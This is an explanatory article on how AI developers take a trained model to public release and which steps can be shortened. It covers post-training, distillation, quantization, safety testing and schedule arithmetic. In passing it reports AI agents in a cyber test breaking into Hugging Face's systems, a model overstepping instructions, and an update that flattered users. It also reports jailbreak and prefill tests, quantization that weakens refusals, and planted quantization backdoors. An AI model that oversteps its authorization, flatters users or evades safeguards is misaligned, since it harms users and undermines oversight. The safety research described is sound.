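# From Release Candidate to Public Release: The Steps in Launching an AI Model and Which Can Be Shortened

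## The steps from a trained model to public release

Launching an AI model means turning a newly trained system into a product the public can use. Training produces a very large file of numbers. Before release, the developer has to finish the model, make it cheap enough to run, measure its abilities, let people try it, test it for danger, build safeguards, write the public documents and decide whether to launch. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took about seven months to do this for GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. Newer models seem to take weeks, judging by the partial dates that developers have published.

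Competition pushes every developer to further shorten the time from trained model to public release. Some steps can easily be shortened by days and others hardly at all, and even a large cut to one step may not bring the release date forward. Understanding why requires a few terms, the order of the steps and a little arithmetic.

### The vocabulary

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, and training means adjusting them. Pre-training is the long first run, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It needs a lot of hardware. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the training run for OpenAI's September 2026 flagship used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which AI companies train their models. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

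A model that has only been through pre-training continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant, which mostly answers questions, or an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the final model behaves. OpenAI's teams often test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them in a single model.

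That combined model is a release candidate, the version a developer proposes to launch unless it fails a test or a reviewer blocks it. The developer may also compress it through distillation, which trains a smaller or cheaper model to imitate it, or quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster and uses less memory.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before public release or without it. Public release opens the model to customers, often in stages that start with a few chosen users, though the developer may stop there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, dates the first wide internal use of an early version to February 24, 2026. Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic published the card and announced that only a limited set of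 partners would get the model, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer it to everyone.

### Why "finished" is a loose word

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI announced the model six and a half to seven and a half months later, on March 14, 2023. In a passage of the announcement that the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) quoted that day, the company said it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning" the model, using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 product page, the human feedback used to train the model included feedback from ChatGPT users.

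ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the GPT-4 released in March 2023 almost certainly had different weights from the model that "finished training" in August 2022. August was probably the end of pre-training, though OpenAI did not describe it that way. Comparing "time from training to release" across models is difficult for the same reason, because the starting point can be the end of pre-training, the first post-trained checkpoint or the final candidate.

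The word is still used loosely. Anthropic keeps several versions of a model at once, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards that it uses for some of the danger tests. The results in its system card for Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot (Anthropic's word for a checkpoint) unless otherwise noted, and some of the more worrying behavior in the card comes from earlier snapshots. OpenAI (2025) warned in its system card for GPT-4.5 that the model customers use might score slightly differently from the one it tested. The reasons it gave included final parameters, system updates and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation).

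Candidates also fail, as when OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026, that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behavior.

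The next step depends on where the fault is. If it is in the weights, as with a habit of overstepping instructions, the company usually does more post-training. This produces a new checkpoint, so the earlier test results describe a model the company no longer plans to sell. A fault in a filter around the model is quicker to fix, but someone still has to check the fix. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, this check was only partly done. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's protections against cyber misuse and that its own red-teaming campaigns (deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully) had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could not properly run its tests on the final configuration.

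### The sequence in brief

After post-training and compression have produced a candidate, it goes into review. OpenAI's May 2025 account is a good guide to this stage. The company wrote it to explain how it came to launch an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and to withdraw it four days later.

Offline evaluations come first on OpenAI's list. Engineers run the candidate on fixed sets of questions and tasks in mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and use the scores as a rough measure of how useful the model will be. OpenAI's in-house experts also spend "significant time" talking to each new model, in sessions informally called vibe checks, to catch what the automated tests miss.

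Safety evaluations come next. OpenAI described some of these tests as "blocking", meaning that a failure stops the launch, while results from the others are only recorded. In May 2025 the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a release. Models that might be at the frontier, near the limit of what any AI system can do, also went through red teaming by staff and outsiders and a check for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

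Small user trials are last on the list. In an A/B test, a small share of users gets the candidate while the rest keep the old model, and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI runs these trials after its safety checks because they involve real users.

The list is out of date in two respects. First, OpenAI promised in the same post to treat behavior problems, including deception and hallucination, as reasons to block a launch. Second, the list includes no check before the company's own staff start using a model, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had added one. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review (a check of whether a model acts as its developer intends) before it opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use, and wrote that it had never done this before. According to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced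 alignment tests that could block wider internal use, and an initial period of restricted use, before staff more broadly could use Astra as a coding agent. An agent with access to a company's own computers can do damage well before any customer uses it, so some safety testing now happens earlier.

After the tests, the developer fixes the problems they revealed and retests the model. It also completes the safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model that prevent harmful use, such as refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and account monitoring. It then writes the system card, and someone decides whether to release the model. Public release happens in phases. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a first phase for businesses, meant to let those businesses address their own vulnerabilities. Documentation continues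 after launch. OpenAI revised the Astra card three times in September, once to correct health-test scores from a misconfigured run, and has since added an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and updates for other released models to its index page, *Deployment safety*.

### A launch with dates

Among 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra seems to have the most complete public record of dates. Most of the dates are in three OpenAI posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

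The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for dangerous capabilities. Its highest level is "Critical", which for cybersecurity means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The record begins after what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, which halted some of Astra's training.

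| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 6–7 | After several days of test results, OpenAI concludes overnight that it cannot rule out the Critical level. It pauses internal Astra work that falls short of its new security rules. |
| August 18 | OpenAI makes the two-week pause public. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run is still on hold. |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts that run. |
| September 1 | OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models there. |
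| September 3 | OpenAI publishes the system card and opens Astra to a limited set of organizations. |
| September 9, 22 and 29 | OpenAI revises the system card. |
| September 28 | OpenAI holds back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. |

The first outside customers got access 27 days after the first warning, apparently because of the work on safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. In August it also had to move research workloads, one at a time, into better isolated computer environments, and a significant number had still not been moved on August 18.

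In the three posts, OpenAI didn't say when Astra's training ended or when outside testers first got access, so readers can't calculate the most useful figure, the time from a complete candidate to release. That period may not have a clear start, because a release candidate is a copy taken from a line of training that then continues. OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on August 28, six days before it released the current version. All of this information comes from the company's own account of its caution.

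### Four things that set a step's duration

Some steps are limited by computing power. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Completing one mostly involves running the model many times, so doubling the number of processors cuts the time roughly in half. But those processors are also needed for serving customers, training the next model, and safety work. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system, which checks models for signs of unauthorized action, added roughly 20% to the computation used by the work it monitored.

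Skilled people's time is harder to get. Experts have to converse with the candidate, attack it, read transcripts and work out why a test failed. They also do much of the elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. OpenAI conceded in the GPT-4.5 card that its tests for dangerous capabilities gave only a lower bound on what the model could do, because more elicitation might have revealed greater ability. A developer in a hurry mostly has to move such people from other work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late November 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

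A company can sometimes replace human work with computation. Instead of having people red team GPT-4.5 directly, OpenAI tested it on sets of attacks that red teamers had written for two earlier systems. OpenAI argued that these sets were still hard enough to be informative, and the scores support this, since GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on only about half of each set. However, the sets could not include attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

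Some steps require waiting. A user trial measures what people do with a model over several days, so it takes days to run. When OpenAI rolled out its flattering update in April 2025, the problem became clear only after two days of use, and withdrawing the update took about 24 hours more. Other waits are set by rules. Anthropic's 24-hour review is a short one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a longer one, announced in November 2026, under which the company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Adding staff or processors doesn't shorten waits set by rules; management has to decide to shorten them.

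Finally, parties outside the company may control when a model is released. An outside evaluator has its own staff and queue of models to test, and laws add filing deadlines. Governments now have the most influence over timing. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved organizations at the US government's request. It also reports that the government had forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all customers, and two weeks later allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and agencies.

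Outside testers also wait for developers. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, along with a version METR calls "railfree". OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to review and approve METR's text before it could be published.

A developer can keep testing a model during an imposed wait. In the GPT-5.6 preview card, OpenAI promised to continue testing while access was limited. At the general release, it reported that expert organizations and trusted partners had attacked the safeguards during that period so that OpenAI could strengthen them.

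### The critical path

How much time shortening a step saves depends on the steps around it. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, sets the earliest possible release date. A step off this path has slack, so shortening it, or delaying it by no more than the slack, does not change that date.

The following schedule is invented, and its numbers come from no developer. Compression takes 5 days. Four kinds of test then start together and run side by side: benchmarks for 4 days, human evaluation for 10, internal safety tests for 15 and outside tests for 20. When all four are over, repair and retest take 10 days, the final documents 4 and the decision 3. Only the longest of the parallel tests counts toward the total:

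$$5 + \max(4, 10, 15, 20) + 10 + 4 + 3 = 42 \text{ days}$$

Suppose the leadership wants the model out sooner and starts cutting tests.

| Change to the invented schedule | Longest remaining test | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outside tests, 20 days | 42 days |
| Benchmarks cut from 4 days to 1 | Outside tests, 20 days | 42 days |
| Outside tests cut from 20 days to 5 | Internal safety tests, 15 days | 37 days |
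| Outside and internal safety tests both cut to 5 | Human evaluation, 10 days | 32 days |

Cutting the benchmarks saves no time, because they had 16 days of slack. Cutting outside testing by 15 days saves 5 days, because the internal safety tests are then the longest step. Cutting those to 5 days as well saves another 5, because human evaluation is then the longest step. Altogether, the company has given up 25 days of safety testing to release the model 10 days earlier. That is a poor trade, and a manager who looks at each step separately could easily miss it.

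Compression, repair, documents and decision each run alone and take up 22 of the 42 days, so every day cut from them brings the release forward by a day. Repair and retest is the longest of these steps and the least predictable, because its length depends on what the tests find. If the retest fails and a second round takes as long as the first, the total rises to 52 days. A hasty test that misses a fault also makes the repair look shorter, so the schedule appears to improve when the testing has got worse.

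Running the four kinds of test side by side is also possible only if they do not need the same people. If one team had to do the human evaluation and the internal safety tests one after the other, the two would take 25 days, longer than the outside tests, and the total would rise to 47 days.

### Saving days without shortening a test

A developer can start tests before the candidate is complete. In the invented schedule, the outside testers could begin work on the uncompressed checkpoint the day compression begins. They would still get their 20 days, but they would finish on day 20, at the same time as the internal safety tests, instead of on day 25. The total would fall to 37 days, the same as when the company cut the outside testers' time by three quarters.

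The remaining savings come from running more steps in parallel. If staff draft the system card during testing, only 1 day of updating remains after the retest, which saves 3 more days and brings the total to 34 days. That is 2 days longer than the schedule that cut 25 days of safety testing.

Developers already do much of this. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout GPT-4.5's training, on early post-trained checkpoints, and finally on the model it launched. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of the same model for 7 days. It had a longer head start on GPT-5, receiving a first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and sharing preliminary results on August 1, before OpenAI released the model on August 7. The GPT-5 dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, so they deserve a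 little caution. According to the same list, red teamers worked with successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024 ahead of its launch on May 13.

Besides saving time, an early start might let outside parties give stronger assurances about safety. METR pointed out in the GPT-4.5 card that tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances, and named testing during development as one thing that might help.

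Starting tests early and running them in parallel both have drawbacks, though smaller ones than cutting tests. A result from an earlier checkpoint may not hold for the model that customers get, so a careful developer will repeat at least part of the test. Parallel testing wastes work when a test finds a serious fault. A company that tests in sequence can stop at the first serious failure and send the candidate back before starting the later tests. If all the tests run at once and a fault found on day 18 requires new post-training, the company is left with four sets of complete or partial results for a model that is no longer the candidate, and it has to repeat much of that work.

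## Post-training, distillation and compression

The invented schedule started from a candidate that needed only 5 days of compression. Making the candidate takes longer, and developers sometimes keep changing it while others test it. How they make and compress it also affects how far the test results apply to the model customers get.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training usually starts with training on ideal responses, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. It raises the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) of a good answer. In symbols, training reduces the loss

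$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the good answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model's current weights $\theta$.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a good answer for every prompt, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes. In mathematics and coding, a program can often produce the score by checking the result or running tests. For tasks without such a check, DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer of the openly available DeepSeek-V4 models, has the model grade answers against written criteria and trains it to grade well.

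The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has published unusually clear figures on how long these steps take. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (weights) took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pre-training took about 47 of those days. The other 9 went to supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The team ran each of these stages several times with different settings, so some of the 9 days presumably went to runs it discarded. The 56 days don't include the research behind the training recipe, which the team already had. Times for a frontier model will differ, but its developers probably also run these stages several times.

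DeepSeek instead trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Its reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model write several answers to one prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. The specialists do not depend on one another, so they can train in parallel, and only the slowest is on the critical path. DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialists into one model. The merge cannot start until all of them are finished, and any later fix to a specialist requires another merge to reach the product.

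### Choosing or averaging checkpoints

The checkpoints near the end of a training run differ from one another partly by chance. A team can test several and keep the best, or it can average their weights:

$$\bar\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = 1$$

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six pre-training checkpoints of A.X K2, a large language model, with more weight on the later ones. It reports that the averaging required almost no extra resources and consistently gave a better model than any of the six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a less favorable trial, in which averaging over windows of 13 and 16 late checkpoints involved a trade-off. The developers kept a single checkpoint as their main base model.

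Averaging weights hardly affects the schedule if it happens before testing. Averaging after testing complicates it more, because the result is a new set of weights that nobody has tested, even if it is close to a tested set.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. For each token $i$ a model computes a score $z_i$, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how sharply the scores translate into probabilities:

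$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At temperature 2 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The ranking is the same, but the higher temperature gives the student more information about the less likely tokens. The standard loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between teacher and student at the same temperature:

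$$L_{\text{distill}} = T^2 \sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}}(T)\,\log\frac{p_i^{\text{teacher}}(T)}{p_i^{\text{student}}(T)}$$

The factor $T^2$ keeps the training signal at roughly the same strength when the temperature changes. The loss is zero when student and teacher agree exactly.

DeepSeek uses a variant to merge its specialists. The student writes its own answers, and training compares its probabilities along the way with those of $N$ expert teachers $E_i$, each with a weight $w_i$:

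$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the student's probabilities and $\pi_{E_i}$ for a teacher's. The formula has no temperature and puts the student first, so the loss is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher gives very low probability. If the teacher came first, the loss would be large when the student gave too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens because estimating the loss from one token at a time, which uses fewer resources, often made training unstable.

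A student smaller than its teacher is a different model, and the developer has to test it as one. Some abilities depend on size more than others. DeepSeek post-trained both sizes of V4 by the same method. At their highest reasoning effort, the smaller Flash scored 91.6% on a coding benchmark against 93.5% for Pro, but only 34.1% against 57.9% on a test of factual knowledge. Both models are students, so this comparison measures the effect of size more than that of distillation. Still, a team that checked only a smaller model's coding score could easily miss how much knowledge it lacked.

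### Quantization

In the simplest version of quantization, software divides a weight $w$ by a scale $s$ and rounds the result to a whole number $q$. To use the weight, it multiplies back:

$$q = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat w = s\,q$$

With 4 bits, $q$ can take 16 values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, a scale of 0.10 is enough. A weight of 0.23 is then stored as 2 and restored as 0.20. Within the range, the error is at most half the scale. An unusually large weight requires a larger scale, which makes the other weights in its group less exact, so software gives each small group of weights, often 32 or 64, its own scale.

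The savings are large. For a model with a trillion parameters:

$$10^{12} \times \frac{16}{8}\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{TB}, \qquad 10^{12} \times \frac{4}{8}\ \text{bytes} = 0.5\ \text{TB}$$

With 80 GB of memory per processor, the weights alone require 25 processors at 16 bits per weight and 7 at 4 bits. Lower precision can also speed up answers, because processors read fewer bytes for each token.

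OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the weights are in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scale shared by 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. In the larger model, 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters would take about 61 GB in this format, and the rest would take about 4 GB at 16 bits. The total of 65 GB matches the file size OpenAI lists and fits on a single 80 GB processor. With all parameters at 16 bits, the model would take 234 GB and need three of these processors.

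### Training with the final format in view

Quantizing a model after training may reduce its quality too much. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes a small Meta model for phones that became much worse after simple rounding. The team instead used quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights while training adjusts a more exact copy of them, so it learns weights that still work after rounding. The unrounded model served as the teacher. Quantization reduced the file from 2.2 GB to 590 MB.

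*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) explains why the method is harder to apply to today's assistants. It fits easily into supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning, rounding has to apply both when the model is trained and when it writes answers, which researchers have explored less. The paper therefore studies distillation as another way to recover accuracy after reinforcement learning.

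DeepSeek included quantization in V4's post-training, for both the teacher models and the student. When the model generates practice answers during reinforcement learning, it runs on the same 4-bit weights that customers will use. OpenAI also post-trained the gpt-oss models with most of their weights in 4 bits.

This approach removes compression as a separate step, which would shorten the invented schedule from 42 days to 37. It also lets every tester work with weights in the format that the company will ship. It requires extra work during training, though the amount may be modest. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) tested a more demanding method, which also runs the training calculations in 4 bits, on the smaller gpt-oss design. The plain version needed 20% more training steps than 16-bit training to reach the same quality, and an improved version needed 5% more.

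### Stable scores and changed answers

Compressing a model after testing it often changes average scores little, but it can lower scores in particular subjects. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 has a trillion parameters and comes in a 4-bit format. *GSQ* (2026) reports cutting most of its expert weights (the parts that handle only some of the tokens) to 2 bits. The model's results stayed close to the original on one mathematics test, improved on another and on coding, and fell on difficult science questions. Testing only mathematics and coding would have missed this drop, which the researchers suspected was caused by the sample text they had used to tune the compression, mostly mathematics and code.

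A model's score can stay the same after compression even though its answers change. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 40 of those wrong but correctly answers 40 that it previously got wrong. Its accuracy is still 80%, although 8% of its results have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes "flips" and reports them across several compression methods. It also reports that compressed models were significantly worse at writing free-form answers.

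In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) asked models that read images 9,000 questions before and after 4-bit quantization. Accuracy barely changed, and only 265 answers (2.9%) flipped. Even when a yes-or-no answer stayed the same, the scores behind it could shift toward those the model produces when given averaged image data instead of the actual picture.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that quantization reduces a model's confidence most on questions where the original was already unsure. This suggests that flips are most likely on those questions. If the same holds for behavior, a bad habit that post-training barely corrected is more likely to return than one it corrected thoroughly. Developers are often still fixing such barely corrected habits shortly before launch.

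### Refusals after quantization

A quantized model may also refuse different requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. One more narrowly missed the quality limit. Refusals fell by 11 to 68 points in these ten cases.

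Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods of 4-bit quantization, which accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the main quality score rose by 8 points while refusals fell by 68. Kadadekar used AI models as judges, and all ten cases remained after a second judge relabeled 11,470 answers. But his quality scores were weak tests of ability because they mostly measured how similar or coherent texts were, so harder benchmarks might have caught some of the damaged models.

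Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, designed a stricter comparison. He gave the same prompts to the original and quantized versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and preregistered his main tests. He also included 8-bit versions as a control, since 8-bit rounding should hardly matter.

In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, against 18.0% for the original, according to an AI judge. Kaya's blind labels showed a larger increase of 19 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). In another test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into complying. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of them, against 45.0%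 for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so the lower rate is not clearly an improvement. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

The control was useful because individual results were unstable. In the test with prewritten openings, the 8-bit versions' answers received different labels from the original's on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates of harmful answers hardly changed. A developer should therefore compare rates, because a different label on a single prompt is poor evidence of a fault.

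The specific rounding errors evidently mattered more than their size. When Kaya shuffled them among the weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. With the real errors at half their size, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of complying with jailbreaks still fell by 5.8 points, roughly half the full effect, although a standard measure of how well it predicted text hardly changed.

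The two studies found opposite changes in the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that GPTQ and AWQ lowered its refusal rate by 21 to 23 points, whereas Kaya's main 4-bit version complied less often than the original. The studies used different prompts and rounding methods, so both results can be correct. Both found only small shifts with Q4_K_M, another popular 4-bit format, though Kadadekar still rejected one of his six models in that format. These results support Kaya's practical conclusion that each quantized version needs its own comparison with the original.

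People can also use compression to change refusals deliberately. *Q-realign* (2026) presents a method that restores refusals during quantization after fine-tuning has weakened them. The method takes less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters. Kaya cites earlier work in which attackers built models that behaved well at full precision but badly after quantization.

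These studies of refusals cover small models, and larger ones may tolerate rounding better. But a developer cannot know whether this holds for its own model without a direct comparison.

### The dispute over earlier checkpoints

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had also run safety tests on intermediate checkpoints that it then continued to develop, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

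The reply may well be true of the weights without fully answering the critics. "Nearly identical" can describe a model after a few more training steps, or after another round of reinforcement learning aimed at its behavior. Kaya's 8-bit results support OpenAI, because those copies differed slightly from the originals and refused at almost the same rates. With half-size errors, however, his model predicted text almost as before but became noticeably less compliant, which supports the critics. OpenAI's flattering update, released that same month, is stronger evidence for the critics, because a fairly routine revision clearly changed the model's manner.

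A developer could settle such a dispute by running the same tests on both versions and publishing both sets of results, along with a description of the training in between. OpenAI had done part of this for GPT-4.5 two months earlier, when it repeated its automated danger tests on the launched model. Repeating human or outside tests takes longer, so a developer could at least compare the two checkpoints automatically and send the final one back to those testers if the results differ by more than a preset limit.

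### Faults that arise after the weights are final

A model can also get worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that served Claude to customers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on processors from Amazon (Trainium), Nvidia (GPUs) and Google (TPUs), and each kind needs its own optimizations.

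From August 5, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that accepts very long inputs. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got several poor answers in a row.

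On August 25, a wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault came from an attempted fix. Some parts of the system calculated at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had added a workaround for one case of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and after the removal the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

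Anthropic had fixed or withdrawn all three by September 12, though the routing fix didn't reach Amazon's platform until September 18. The company's usual checks with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small groups of users had missed the problem. Anthropic explained that the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Afterwards, the company built more sensitive tests, said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient method.

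The account covers answer quality and does not mention refusals, so it is not evidence that Claude became less safe. But none of the three faults was in the weights, so a test on a company's research servers would have missed them all. Before launch, the developer should therefore repeat at least its automated tests through the service customers will use.

### What a developer can shorten here

Extra rounds of training are the easiest thing to cut. Once a checkpoint is good enough, the company can launch it and leave further improvement for the next version, though the model will be weaker at launch. The Allen Institute did this when it released Olmo 3 and then continued reinforcement learning to make the stronger Olmo 3.1. But if the extra round was meant to fix dangerous behavior, cutting it means releasing a model that still has that behavior.

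Better software can save time without this drawback. Ettinger and colleagues report that improvements to their system made reinforcement learning four times as fast. A developer with spare processors can also test different settings in parallel.

Efficiency work can often wait until after launch if the company is willing to pay for more hardware. At 8 bits, a model with a trillion parameters needs 1 TB for its weights, which takes 13 of the 80 GB processors instead of the 7 needed at 4 bits. In return, the company takes a smaller risk of changing the model's behavior. The 8-bit versions stayed close to the originals in both refusal studies. No shift exceeded 2.6 points in Kadadekar's study, and Kaya found none distinguishable from zero. The company can release a 4-bit version later, once someone has compared it with the original.

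This option is less attractive for a very large model. In a draft announcement that leaked in March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos was very expensive to serve and that the company was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. A general release would therefore have had to wait for compression. Anthropic also limited the April release because of the model's cyber abilities, so it is unclear how long the efficiency work alone would have delayed a general launch.

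Every late change also uses up some testing time. The following minimum is a judgment based on the evidence above, not a developer's rule.

| Change after testing | What happens to earlier results | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Another round of post-training | They describe an older checkpoint | All automated tests, plus human red teaming of the behavior that the training could affect |
| Averaging of checkpoints | They describe similar but different weights | All automated tests |
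| Distillation into a smaller model | They describe a different model | All tests |
| Quantization | Average scores may hold while refusals shift | A comparison with the original on accuracy, harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests |
| New serving software or processors | They describe the same weights in different surroundings | Automated tests through the customer service, before and after launch |

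Most of these repeats need computing power more than staff, so they can be quick. The main temptation is to make them too small. Kaya's comparison on 400 jailbreak prompts had a margin of error of about ±4 points, so it could detect a 10-point shift but not a 1-point one. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so cutting it to 1 point would take 16 times as many, or about 6,400.

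Kadadekar proposes saving some of this work by scoring how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed and sending only the versions with larger changes to full safety tests. On his own data, this method caught all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous cases and cleared 23 of 45 quantized versions. But he tuned the score on the same data and warns that it needs recalibration for other systems.

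Automated judges can also be wrong in the same direction throughout a test. In Kaya's test with prewritten openings, the judge labeled 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, while Kaya himself labeled 38% as harmful. Much of the gap came from replies that were cut off by the length limit just as the model was starting to comply. More prompts would not have corrected this, so even in a quick retest, someone needs to read a sample of the answers.

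## Capability benchmarks

After choosing the weights and their format, a developer measures what the candidate can do. In the hypothetical schedule, cutting the 4 days of benchmarks saved no time. Companies also publish benchmark scores in launch announcements, so a hurried team may be tempted to use whatever flattering scores it has at launch.

### A run, step by step

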